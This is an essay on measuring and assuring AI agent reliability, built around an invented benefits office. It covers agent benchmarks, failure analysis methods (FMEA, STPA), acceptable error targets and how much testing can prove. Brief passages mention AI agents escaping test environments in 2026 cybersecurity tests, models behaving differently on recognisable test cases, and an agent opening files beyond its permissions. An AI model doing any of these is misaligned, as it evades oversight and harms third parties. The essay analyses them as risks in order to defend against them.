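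Newer models broke fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind, which matters to any office that pays people. Calibration also improved, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, though it had started out poor. Every agent remained overconfident on the airline tasks, where, for most models, accepting only answers with high stated confidence worked no better than accepting answers at random. On GAIA, discrimination (how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones) stagnated or got worse.

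Outcome consistency hardly improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to reach a solution. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. In some tasks the order matters. A benefits office, for example, would care whether its system checks a claimant's identity before or after opening the file.

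Several models lost considerable accuracy on GAIA when questions were casually rephrased, whereas scores for coping with tool faults were close to the maximum. The fault result looks stronger than it is. In the paper's pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so all three retries fail in only 10.5% of cases. If the experiment ran as printed, the agent received a fault on only about 2% of calls, a much milder test than one in which it received all the faults injected into 20% of calls.

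The results have other limits. Twenty-six airline tasks are very few, and five runs can only give a success rate in steps of 20 percentage points. Database records and exact answers determined whether a task had succeeded, but GPT-4o judged rule-breaking and harm from transcripts, and it can make mistakes.

The team also used a single agent design, or scaffold, for each benchmark. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it, and it can affect performance as much as the model does. Several members of Rabanser's team also worked on *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents could reproduce the results of published research by rerunning its code. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 94.9% of tasks with one scaffold and 51.3% with another. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but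 the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. An office that switched from one of those two scaffolds to the other would see the same average score, but a different set of people would get wrong answers.

Rabanser and colleagues do not claim to have measured reliability in the classical sense, which requires an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. They consider all three ill-defined for general-purpose agents at present. A benefits office can estimate its distribution of demands more easily than the maker of a general assistant can, because it has last year's claims on file and can see the mix of claims coming in. The metrics also leave out availability and maintainability, which Rabanser and colleagues treat as properties of the infrastructure that serves the model.

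### The success rate behind a time horizon

Capability figures are often defined at a particular success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. The best-known figure uses a probability of 50%, but METR also calculates one for 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of one working day therefore fails half the time at tasks of that length.

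To see how far the horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of eight hours and its odds of success double each time task length halves.

| Required success rate | Odds of success to failure | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 hours |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | about 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | about 29 seconds |

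The same model can be relied on for a day's work or only half a minute's, depending on how often its user can tolerate failure. The bottom rows depend heavily on the assumed curve. Very short tasks may fail for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an ambiguous form or a tool that returns nothing, so a curve fitted to results near 50% is a poor basis for estimating a 99.9% horizon.

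If the curve keeps the same shape as the model improves, the horizons in every row grow by the same factor. Doubling the 50% horizon to 16 hours would also double the 98% horizon. Reliability would then improve along with capability, although an institution that needs a 98% success rate would have to wait longer for a model that can do a given task at that rate.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

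This leads to an objection that Rabanser and colleagues themselves discuss. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it can assign full confidence to every answer without being overconfident. If models are approaching perfect accuracy, measuring reliability separately may seem pointless.

They reply that the argument holds only if accuracy is perfect. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and the reply predicts that this will continue because researchers keep designing harder tests. Meanwhile, two equally accurate models can differ in ways that matter to a user, such as whether they fail on the same tasks each time or at random.

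The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. If the average success rate over all tasks is a, then pass^5 lies between a⁵ and a, and outcome consistency lies between (2a − 1)² and 1. At 90% accuracy, pass^5 can range from 59% to 90%, and consistency from 0.64 to 1. At 99%, the ranges shrink to 95–99% and 0.96–1. Two models can therefore differ less on these measures as accuracy approaches 100%.

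*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that require long chains of dependent calls to software services. All the models scored between 85.4% and 92.3% on pass@5, which counts a task as solved if at least one of the five runs succeeds. Scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1% on pass^5, which requires all five runs to succeed. For the best models, pass^5 was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average score, while for GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, it was 26.3 points below. On these tasks, the strongest models were also very consistent, while the weaker ones could complete most tasks but not on every run.

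*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, at diagnosing the root causes of faults, with three runs per case. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The stronger model mostly improved reliability in this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that consistency lags behind capability.

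Nadgir and colleagues likewise found that more accurate agents were more consistent, though they tested only five. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their stated confidence averaged 32.1%. That confidence tracked how many errors they had met while using their tools, which was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. No agent's confidence separated successes from failures better than chance, so it could not be used to flag the remaining mistakes.

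Consistency can also depend on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorted analytical tasks by whether the right decision was to go ahead, divert or stop. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash was steadier when it should go ahead and unreliable when it should stop, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse pattern. On one of the three kinds of task, 11 of the 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts. An office's mix of tasks may differ from the test's, so a model that is consistent overall in testing could still be inconsistent on the claims it ought to refuse or pass to a person.

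This evidence partly supports the objection. A separate measure of consistency adds little for well-structured tasks that the best models nearly always complete, but it adds a good deal where tasks remain hard, as in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, and in any office that depends on confidence figures to choose what staff check.

Scale weakens the objection further. A system that decided 99.9% of the benefits office's claims without a serious mistake would still make serious mistakes on 500 claims a year. The office would need to know whether those mistakes affected people with nothing else to live on, and how soon anyone noticed them. Even a model that never made a mistake couldn't decide claims during an outage at its supplier.

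### What ordinary evaluations contribute

A benchmark provides the right answer for every case at once, whereas a working office may learn of a wrongful refusal only when an appeal succeeds months later, and may never learn of one that nobody appealed. Benchmarks also let evaluators change one thing at a time. Without Nadgir and colleagues' controlled comparison, a buyer who saw GPT-5.4 fail half its tasks might have blamed the model for failures that were largely due to the scaffold.

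An office can reject a model that fails half of a fair sample of test claims under good conditions without studying how it recovers from faults. A high score is only a reason to study the model more closely, and only if the test is sound. When Nadgir and colleagues inspected the logs of agents that scored near the top of their benchmark, they found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in another 20. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these flaws.

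The team argues that evaluators should keep using a test after the leading scores have converged, because it can still separate models on other grounds. Two of their agents scored 97.4%, but one cost about 60% less to run. Five of the paper's own authors also tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers, with and without an AI agent, and took 2.11 times as long without one. The trial was small and used specialists, but it measured people and a system working together, which is closer to how an office would use the system than a score for the model alone.

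Institutions can build the reliability metrics into their own tests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts measures from Rabanser and colleagues but reports each one separately, without an overall score. It also has the tester set pass marks before the runs begin, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the results. It recommends extra runs where the results vary or a mistake would be serious.

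The benefits office could follow this pattern with 400 old claims on which two experienced officers agree. It would run each claim five times, with the claimant's statement reworded in some runs and the tax records unavailable in others. The 2,000 runs would equal the system's workload on an ordinary day. At a 2% rate of serious errors, one pass through the 400 claims under normal conditions would produce about eight. Eight cases are enough for staff to start tracing causes, but too few to estimate how often each cause will recur over a year.

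## Deciding what counts as failure and how much is tolerable

A test on 400 old claims can turn up eight serious errors only if somebody has already decided what a serious error is. The office also has to decide which parts of its work the count covers, under what conditions, and how many errors it can tolerate. Engineers of critical systems settle these matters before they measure anything. Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in engineering a system such as an autopilot, and most of them carry over to the invented benefits office:

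1. Describe the environment. For an autopilot this includes the weather and the ways in which sensors fail. For the office it includes claimants, payslips, and tax records that may be out of date.
2. State the requirements as effects on that environment. The office must pay people what the law entitles them to.
3. Analyse the hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, such as a refusal based on a misread payslip.
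4. Write safety requirements, which limit how often failures may occur and lay down what protection must exist. In civil aviation, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Validate the requirements by checking that they deal with every hazard, including those the protections create. A fire-suppression system can itself fail, and a rule that holds doubtful claims can leave people without money.
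6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it satisfies the safety requirements.
8. Assemble the assurance case for putting it into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby report that no failure in step 7 has caused an accident in a modern aircraft, although the industry verifies its software mostly by elementary means such as code review and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to step 5, sometimes with roots in the earlier steps or in the organisation. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor. The requirements had not addressed how likely or dangerous that single fault was.

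This pattern arises partly because the aviation industry rarely makes coding mistakes, so its remaining accidents have other causes. An AI project cannot assume that step 7 will go as well, because engineers do not understand a trained model the way they understand flight software. The office therefore faces the same trouble with requirements as aviation and Robodebt, as well as a verification problem that aviation has largely solved.

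### The boundary and the envelope

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) advise engineers to draw the system boundary around the parts they have some control over. The office can control whether it sends a refusal based on one unconfirmed figure, but not how employers lay out payslips or whether a landlord evicts a tenant who falls behind with the rent. A model bought from a supplier belongs inside the boundary to the extent that the contract gives the office some control over it, for example over when updates take effect. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world, as a reminder that delivering software is itself a source of risk.

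The office then states the operational envelope within which its failure rate holds. Pan and colleagues include users, inputs, tools, hostile conditions and the changes that operators expect. The envelope might cover claims from employees who submit legible documents in English, assessed using tax records less than a month old and the current benefit rules. The office should also state whether the rate still holds when someone submits a forged payslip.

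Makers of self-driving cars use the same idea. A car may have to hand over control when it leaves the conditions for which its makers have assured it, so, as Bloomfield and Rushby note, it must reliably recognise when it has left them. Likewise, the office has to recognise a payslip in Polish, or a claim under a rule that changed yesterday, before the AI decides the case.

A narrow envelope makes a low failure rate easier to achieve. If the office leaves out self-employed claimants, whose income is hard to work out, its failure rate will improve while those claimants wait longest for a decision. The office should therefore publish the share of claims that fall outside the envelope, and how long those people wait, next to the failure rate.

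### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine each component to identify how it could fail, why, with what effect, and what would prevent or limit the damage. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes this as reasoning forward from the component. It also describes an extension that ranks failures by criticality, usually a function of severity and probability.

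Many teams score a failure's severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Suppose the office scores a misread payslip 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which gives 224. A wrong telephone number in its letters scores 4, 8 and 7, which also gives 224. If the office relies on the risk priority number, it will treat the two failures alike, although the misread payslip takes away people's income and the wrong telephone number mostly wastes their time.

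The scores are also subjective. If a colleague rates the occurrence of misread payslips 5 instead of 4, the total rises to 280. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to use language models for some of this work, and reports that they can suggest failure modes but score them inconsistently, so people still have to check the results. An office that already records its mistakes should use the recorded frequencies and keep severity in a separate column.

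### When every part works

Leveson and Thomas object that FMEA is used to find broken components, whereas many accidents in complex systems involve none. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had sensors in its legs that signalled touchdown to the software. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs produced false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) stresses that every component performed exactly as designed.

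An office can fail in the same way. Suppose the AI suspends a payment if a requested document is not in the file after ten days, and the post room scans letters within five days. A document that arrives on day 8 may not reach the file until day 12, so the payment stops on day 10 even though the claimant, the post room and the AI have all followed their rules. The AI has treated a document that was not in the file as one that was not sent. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites Leveson's explanation that accidents often happen when a controller's model of a process does not match the process.

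System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method Leveson and Thomas teach, looks for such interactions in four steps.

The analysis begins with the losses that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as an entitled person going without money. Analysts then derive hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to a loss. For example, "the office stops a payment while the claimant's evidence is still waiting" is a hazard, and inverting it gives the constraint that the office must not stop a payment while evidence is waiting. "The model misreads a payslip" is a cause rather than a hazard, and listing it here would narrow the search too early. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage.

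The second step is to diagram who controls what and what information they get back. In the office, the diagram would show the AI suspending payments, caseworkers overriding the AI, and managers setting quotas for caseworkers. It would also show which of these people, if any, receive appeal results.

The analysts then ask when each control action would be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist that covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Checking for mistimed actions reveals the post-room problem, and checking for prolonged ones reveals a suspension that continues after the claimant has proved the income.

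The last step is to identify what could cause each unsafe action. For human operators, *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists missing or late information, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and faulty instructions.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies this method to Avola, a real benefits tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. According to a public register of algorithms, the caseworkers have the final say. In one scenario, which the analysts worked out but did not observe, a check against official records fails and the caseworker misses it because the organisation regards software that "implements the law" as free of error. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and disagreeing with Avola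 may mean writing a justification for quality-assurance staff to inspect. An FMEA of the software alone would have left out this justification report.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, and at lower cost. They are promoting their own method and refer readers to workshop presentations for the evidence, so the claim needs independent support. Bloomfield and Rushby mention one outside application. Jatho and colleagues used STPA to find previously unrecognised hazards in a system that monitors drug prescriptions and in a police face-recognition system. The work can take months. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that its three analysts met regularly from February to August 2023 to complete two analyses of machine-learning systems, one of them for an artificial pancreas.

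*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) treats FMEA and STPA as complementary, which seems right for the office. STPA revealed the clash between the scanning time and the deadline, but it does not estimate how many of the day's 2,000 claims the clash will affect.

### Four levels of AI failure

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels.

- **Component.** The model, the data or the software fails in the ordinary sense, for instance by making a wrong prediction or timing out.
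- **Operational loop.** Individual outputs may look plausible, but the system picks the wrong tool, skips a check, retries without end or asks for help too late.
- **Agent conduct.** The system does something it has no authority to do, or breaks a requirement of honesty, privacy or safety.
- **Network and governance.** Reliability is lost between several agents or in the way people manage them. One agent might summarise a claimant's documents for another and leave out that a large payment was a one-off bonus.

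One incident can involve all four levels. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues assign the discovery of a way out to the component level, continuing past the intended limits to the operational loop, the unauthorised effects to conduct, and the weak oversight to governance. The levels can also be hard to tell apart. Pan and colleagues class Air Canada's wrong advice on fares as mainly a component failure, but one could equally blame the management that let a chatbot and a web page give opposite rules. The framework is more useful as a list of places to look for problems than as a way to assign each failure to a single level.

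Three rows of the office's failure table might look like this:

| Failure | Level | Likely cause | Result | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model takes yearly pay for monthly pay | Component | Unfamiliar payslip layout | An entitled person receives a refusal | The figure disagrees with tax records | Send that layout to staff |
| The tax-records service times out and the system decides anyway | Operational loop | No rule for an incomplete check | Some decisions rest on unconfirmed income | Decisions with no completed check on file | Block decisions until the check finishes |
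| The system opens a former partner's file to confirm an address, then makes the correct award | Agent conduct | Permissions that are too broad | The claimant gets the right money, but the office has breached someone else's privacy | The access log shows a file unconnected with the claim | Restrict access to the files each claim needs |

An office that checked only whether decisions matched entitlements would count the third row as a success. The former partner would consider it a failure, and the same permissions might let the system alter a file next time. Unauthorised access therefore needs its own count, with a target of zero. Pan and colleagues would enforce such limits through permissions that the agent cannot waive, rather than through its instructions.

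They also count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model can produce its written reasoning after it has reached its answer. The office can more usefully check the reason it gives in the letter, since a lawful refusal that cites the wrong rule may lead a claimant to appeal on the wrong point.

### One serious error in 10,000

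In its main measure, the office could count a decision as seriously wrong if it deprives someone of at least a month's benefit, or pays at least a month's benefit that the person will later have to repay. It should report the two kinds of error separately. Otherwise managers could reduce overpayments by refusing more people, and the combined total might stay the same.

Smaller mistakes go into a separate count, because adding them up requires somebody to decide how much weight each one gets, and no measurement can supply that weight. Pan and colleagues multiply frequency by average severity, much as Rabanser and colleagues do in their safety score. If a £5 underpayment has a severity of 1 and an eviction has a severity of 500, then 10,000 underpayments weigh the same as 20 evictions. If the office had given an eviction a severity of 5,000, they would weigh the same as two.

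The office sets its target at one seriously wrong decision in 10,000. With 500,000 claims a year, that allows 50 such decisions, or one every five working days. The target applies to the whole service, so the model, the checks and the staff together have to prevent 9,950 of the 10,000 serious errors the AI would otherwise make in a year.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from human performance when setting a tolerable failure rate, but warn that society may forgive machines less. They quote a former head of Volkswagen, who said that 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although human drivers there kill about ten times as many. They think the public may demand that such cars be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. If caseworkers get 3% of claims seriously wrong, the office's target is 300 times stricter than their record. The comparison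 with road deaths is loose, though, because an office can reverse a refusal.

A strict target could also do harm if the office held back a system with a better record than its staff until it reached one in 10,000. The office could instead start using the system once it had a better record than staff, and set a fixed date for meeting the target. Similarly, British safety practice requires even a tolerable risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. Claimants in the early years would bear more of the risk than later ones, without having volunteered for it.

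### Who may set the target

Bloomfield and Rushby say that whether a risk is tolerable is a social and political issue that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety considered these questions together, and the Health and Safety Executive has published how it decides them. In the benefits office, taxpayers gain from lower costs and most claimants gain from quicker decisions, while a few claimants lose their income. The supplier and the office's managers should not set the safety target, because they have too much to gain from a lax one. Engineers can say what each level of safety would cost, but a minister who answers to parliament should choose the target and publish it after hearing from claimants.

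*AllotNet* (2026), which presents a tool for allocating humanitarian aid, notes that the EU's AI Act covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential assistance. From 2 December 2027, the requirements for these systems include human oversight and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. Neither requirement sets a tolerable error rate, so someone still has to choose one.

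The 50 wrong decisions are still unlawful, even if the target was properly chosen. Each person affected keeps the full right to the money and to an appeal. The office should count a wrong decision when it sends the letter, whatever happens afterwards. If it subtracted mistakes corrected on appeal, and half were corrected, it could make 100 wrong decisions and report 50. Counting only successful appeals would be worse, since the office could then improve its figures by making appeals harder. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues, using a hypothetical welfare system, that the burden of correcting mistakes should not fall too heavily on applicants.

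The average can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 5,000 of the year's claims come from people with several irregular jobs, and 40 of the 50 wrong decisions fall on them. Their error rate is one in 125, while everyone else's is about one in 50,000, yet the office has still met its overall target. According to the same paper, low income and irregular work are signs of vulnerability and also the kind of data in which inaccuracies do the most damage. The office therefore needs an error ceiling for each such group as well as for the whole. At the target rate, a group with 5,000 claims a year would have one serious error every two years on average. A single year's count would reveal a problem as large as 40 errors but might miss a group with double the average risk.

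### Tasks without a complete specification

Most claims have a right answer in law, but a letter explaining a refusal can be good in more ways than anyone could list. Without a complete specification, there may seem to be no standard for judging such a letter a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this argument. They write that AI projects often have no explicit functional requirements, and that the hazards of a general-purpose model depend on uses its maker cannot foresee.

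The office can still specify what a letter must never do, such as give a wrong amount or appeal deadline, reveal another person's details, or discourage an appeal. Protection systems in nuclear plants similarly keep a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, within limits without needing a detailed model of the reactor core. Engineers can identify the outcomes to forbid by using an established method, in which they consider what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby would add cases where the output "is a lie", "is biased" or "is offensive". This is easier for a system with one job, because its hazards follow from the job and the setting.

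A blank letter would satisfy every prohibition, so the office must also require each letter to include at least the decision, the main reason for it and how to challenge it. The office's list of forbidden outcomes will also have gaps. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, and within a day they had taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Microsoft should have anticipated this, though such a failure is easier to see in hindsight.

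Some unacceptable outcomes are also vaguely defined. If two experienced caseworkers read the same 200 letters and disagree about whether 20 of them are misleading, the office cannot meaningfully set a limit of one misleading letter in 10,000. It can set that limit for wrong appeal deadlines, because a program can check each deadline against the date on file.

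## How much testing can prove

Suppose the benefits office tests its whole service, including checks and staff, on 1,000 claims and finds no serious errors. This does not show that the service meets the target of one serious error in 10,000 claims, because a service with ten times that error rate would still process 1,000 claims without a serious error more than a third of the time. The office needs a larger test, and it can calculate the size required.

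### The bound from a clean test

If the service gets each claim seriously wrong with probability p, and the claims are independent, the probability of no serious error in n claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. The office looks for the value of p at which having no serious errors would be unlikely, which statisticians conventionally take to mean a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

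After n cases without a failure, therefore, the office can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule comes from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who may assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has come to harm. The 95% describes the test rather than the service. A service with a true failure rate of 3/n or worse has at most a 5% chance of getting through n cases without a failure.

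For a target of one in 10,000, n is about 30,000 claims. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one officer.

One serious error among the 30,000 would not prove that the service misses its target, but the office would need to check more claims to show that the service meets it. The probability of at most one error in n claims is about e⁻ⁿᵖ(1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. The office therefore needs about 47,400 claims with no more than one error, or 63,000 with no more than two. Before it starts checking, the office has to decide how many errors to allow. If it plans to check 30,000 claims and adds the other 17,400 only after seeing an error, a service exactly at the target gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

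Even a good service can easily fail the 30,000-claim test. One that gets exactly one claim in 10,000 wrong will fail 19 times out of 20, and one with a tenth of that error rate will pass about three times out of four. An office that buys a system that is only just good enough probably won't be able to prove that it is with a test of this size.

### Aircraft and offices

Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could confirm such a figure before putting software into service. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer revises an initial belief about the failure rate as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a program will run for another t hours after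 t₀ hours without a failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years, would therefore give only an even chance of another billion.

Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion using classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing ten copies at once would take an average of 114,000 years to produce one failure.

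Repairing faults as tests reveal them does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault they found. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% within its first six repairs. They estimated that meeting the aircraft standard would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

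The office's target is far easier to test, because it allows one failure in 10,000 decisions. Butler and Finelli recognise an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that a system meets the aircraft failure rate takes over a million years if it handles ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it handles one a month. They add that somebody has to judge whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. The office has this problem, because its computers might rerun 30,000 old claims in days, but its officers would need 10,000 hours to check the results.

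Littlewood and Strigini argued that every claim, at every level of confidence, needs a certain amount of evidence, and that whether it is practical to gather that evidence depends on the system. Later writers often credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but they reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Their 1993 paper does mention guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The benefits office has set its target at the same figure, for a service built around a model that engineers understand much less well than such software.

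### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases come from real use, are independent, and are judged correctly, and if the system doesn't change. AI makes each of these assumptions harder to satisfy.

Bloomfield and Rushby stress that testers must sample at random from the operational profile, the mix of cases the system will actually meet. The office's sample of last year's claims represents only last year's mix. Suppose a new kind of employment contract later accounts for 1% of claims, and the service gets 5% of those seriously wrong. This adds five serious errors per 10,000 claims, five times the total the target allows. Testing the service on 30,000 of last year's claims without a serious error would not have revealed this problem.

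Errors are not independent when one cause produces many of them. If the 30,000 claims come from the staff of 600 employers, 50 from each, and the AI misreads either all of an employer's payslips or none, the office has run 600 independent tests rather than 30,000. Finding no errors then shows only that fewer than one employer in 200 has a layout that the AI misreads. Real failures are rarely this clustered, but clustering can still change a conclusion. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. For two of the four companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as independent events would. One of these was Waymo, whose rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once the analysts allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

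The verdicts also have to be right. If the officers who check claims miss a random 30% of the serious errors, the office needs about 42,900 clean claims instead of 30,000. If they miss a particular kind of error, such as a plausible figure taken from the wrong column, checking more claims will not help. False alarms matter too. A service that exactly meets the target makes about three serious errors in 30,000 claims, while a checker who wrongly objects to one correct decision in 1,000 would raise about 30 false alarms over the same claims, so someone needs to review every objection.

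The office could save most of the 10,000 hours by comparing the service's decisions with the ones caseworkers made on the same past claims. If caseworkers got 3% seriously wrong and the service gets almost none wrong, the two will disagree on about 900 claims, which officers could review in 300 hours. But the comparison will not reveal mistakes that the service shares with the caseworkers. A model trained on their decisions may well have learned some of their mistakes, and everyone may have misread the same rule.

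Using a second AI model as the judge has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues warn that rankings of AI agents and decisions to deploy them can change with the choice of judge. The office can test the judge on decisions with planted errors. By the 3/n rule, a judge that catches all 60 planted errors misses fewer than 5% of errors, but this holds only for errors like the planted ones. Littlewood and Strigini made the general point in 2011 that once faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, the main doubts shifted to whether the test set-up and the judging of results were trustworthy.

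Test evidence holds only until the system is updated. Pan and colleagues recommend that an institution record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. If the supplier replaced the model every three months and the office repeated the full test each time, it would need about 24 full-time checkers. Even a repair raises this problem. An office that finds one serious error can leave the service alone and keep testing until it reaches 47,400 claims, or it can fix the cause and start counting again from zero. The old count does not simply carry over because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and only a long run without failures gives confidence that it has not.

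A model might also behave differently under test. If test claims have invented names and unusually tidy documents, and the model responds to these signs, it may make no errors on them but still make errors on real claims. Repeating the test would not reveal the difference. The office can avoid this problem by sampling live claims that the service has already decided and checking them before the letters go out. The model then receives nothing that marks a claim as part of a test.

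### Counting what the office already knows

The bound assumes the office has no evidence beyond its test results. Bayesian methods let it count other evidence, which can greatly reduce the testing needed. In conservative Bayesian inference, a method Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers first examine a system's design closely enough to estimate how likely it is to contain no faults. They then make the most pessimistic assumption about how often the system would fail if it did contain faults. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if engineers are 95% confident that there are no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely.

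A simplified calculation shows where this confidence comes from. Let θ be the engineers' prior probability that the system has no faults, and q its failure rate per case if it has some. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m are clean as well is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ].

Since nobody knows q, the engineers use the value that makes this chance lowest.

| Belief before testing | Chance that the next n cases are clean | Chance that the next 10n cases are clean |
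|---|---|---|
| No useful knowledge (Littlewood and Strigini's formula) | 50% | 9% |
| 50% sure of no faults | 83% or more | 60% or more |
| 95% sure of no faults | 99% or more | 96% or more |

Before running any tests, engineers who are 95% sure that a system has no faults would expect at least a 95% chance that it will handle 10n cases without failing. Testing raises that chance only to 96%, so nearly all their confidence comes from examining the design.

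The benefits office cannot use this method for its AI model because it knows the model has faults. Without checks, the model gets 2% of claims seriously wrong. The method suits a short program that compares the appeal deadline in each letter with the date on file, because engineers can read every line of the program.

For the service as a whole, the office might count the record of an earlier version. If that version decided 10,000 claims without a serious error and the office counts all of them, it needs 20,000 more. If it counts half, it needs 25,000. How much to count is a matter of judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity between software products exists. A supplier's track record is even weaker evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer who starts with no knowledge, n successes in n projects give the next project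 a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-12 chance of failure.

"No knowledge" is hard to define. The starting belief behind the 50% and 9% in the table also leads to the 3/n bound, but another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/n and would let the office stop after about 19,000 clean claims. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such choices can give conflicting advice, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when people use them in later decisions. Suppose the office's existing service has a long record of one serious error per 2,000 claims, and a new one has decided 3,000 claims without any. The upper bound for the new service is one in 1,000, so a manager who compares the two figures will keep the old service. If the office has sound reasons to expect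 about one in 5,000 from the new service, keeping the old one will harm more claimants. Winkler and colleagues would have the office state what it believes and why, rather than add a safety margin. This is good advice for choosing between systems, but a supplier can abuse it, so someone without a stake in the sale should set the starting belief.

### Provoking rare failures

Random sampling spends most of its effort on easy claims. Accelerated testing concentrates on the conditions in which failures are more likely. Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

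- Use-rate acceleration puts the system through more tasks than it would meet in the same period of service.
- Input acceleration feeds it corrupted, hostile or unusually difficult cases.
- Environment acceleration disturbs its surroundings, for instance by making tools fail or changing data formats.

These tests can help estimate the failure rate if the office knows how common the difficult cases are. Suppose 1% of claims include a payslip that shows monthly and yearly pay side by side. The office collects 3,000 such claims and finds no serious errors, so the failure rate on them is below one in 1,000. They therefore contribute less than one serious error per 100,000 claims overall. A random sample would need 300,000 claims to contain as many of these payslips.

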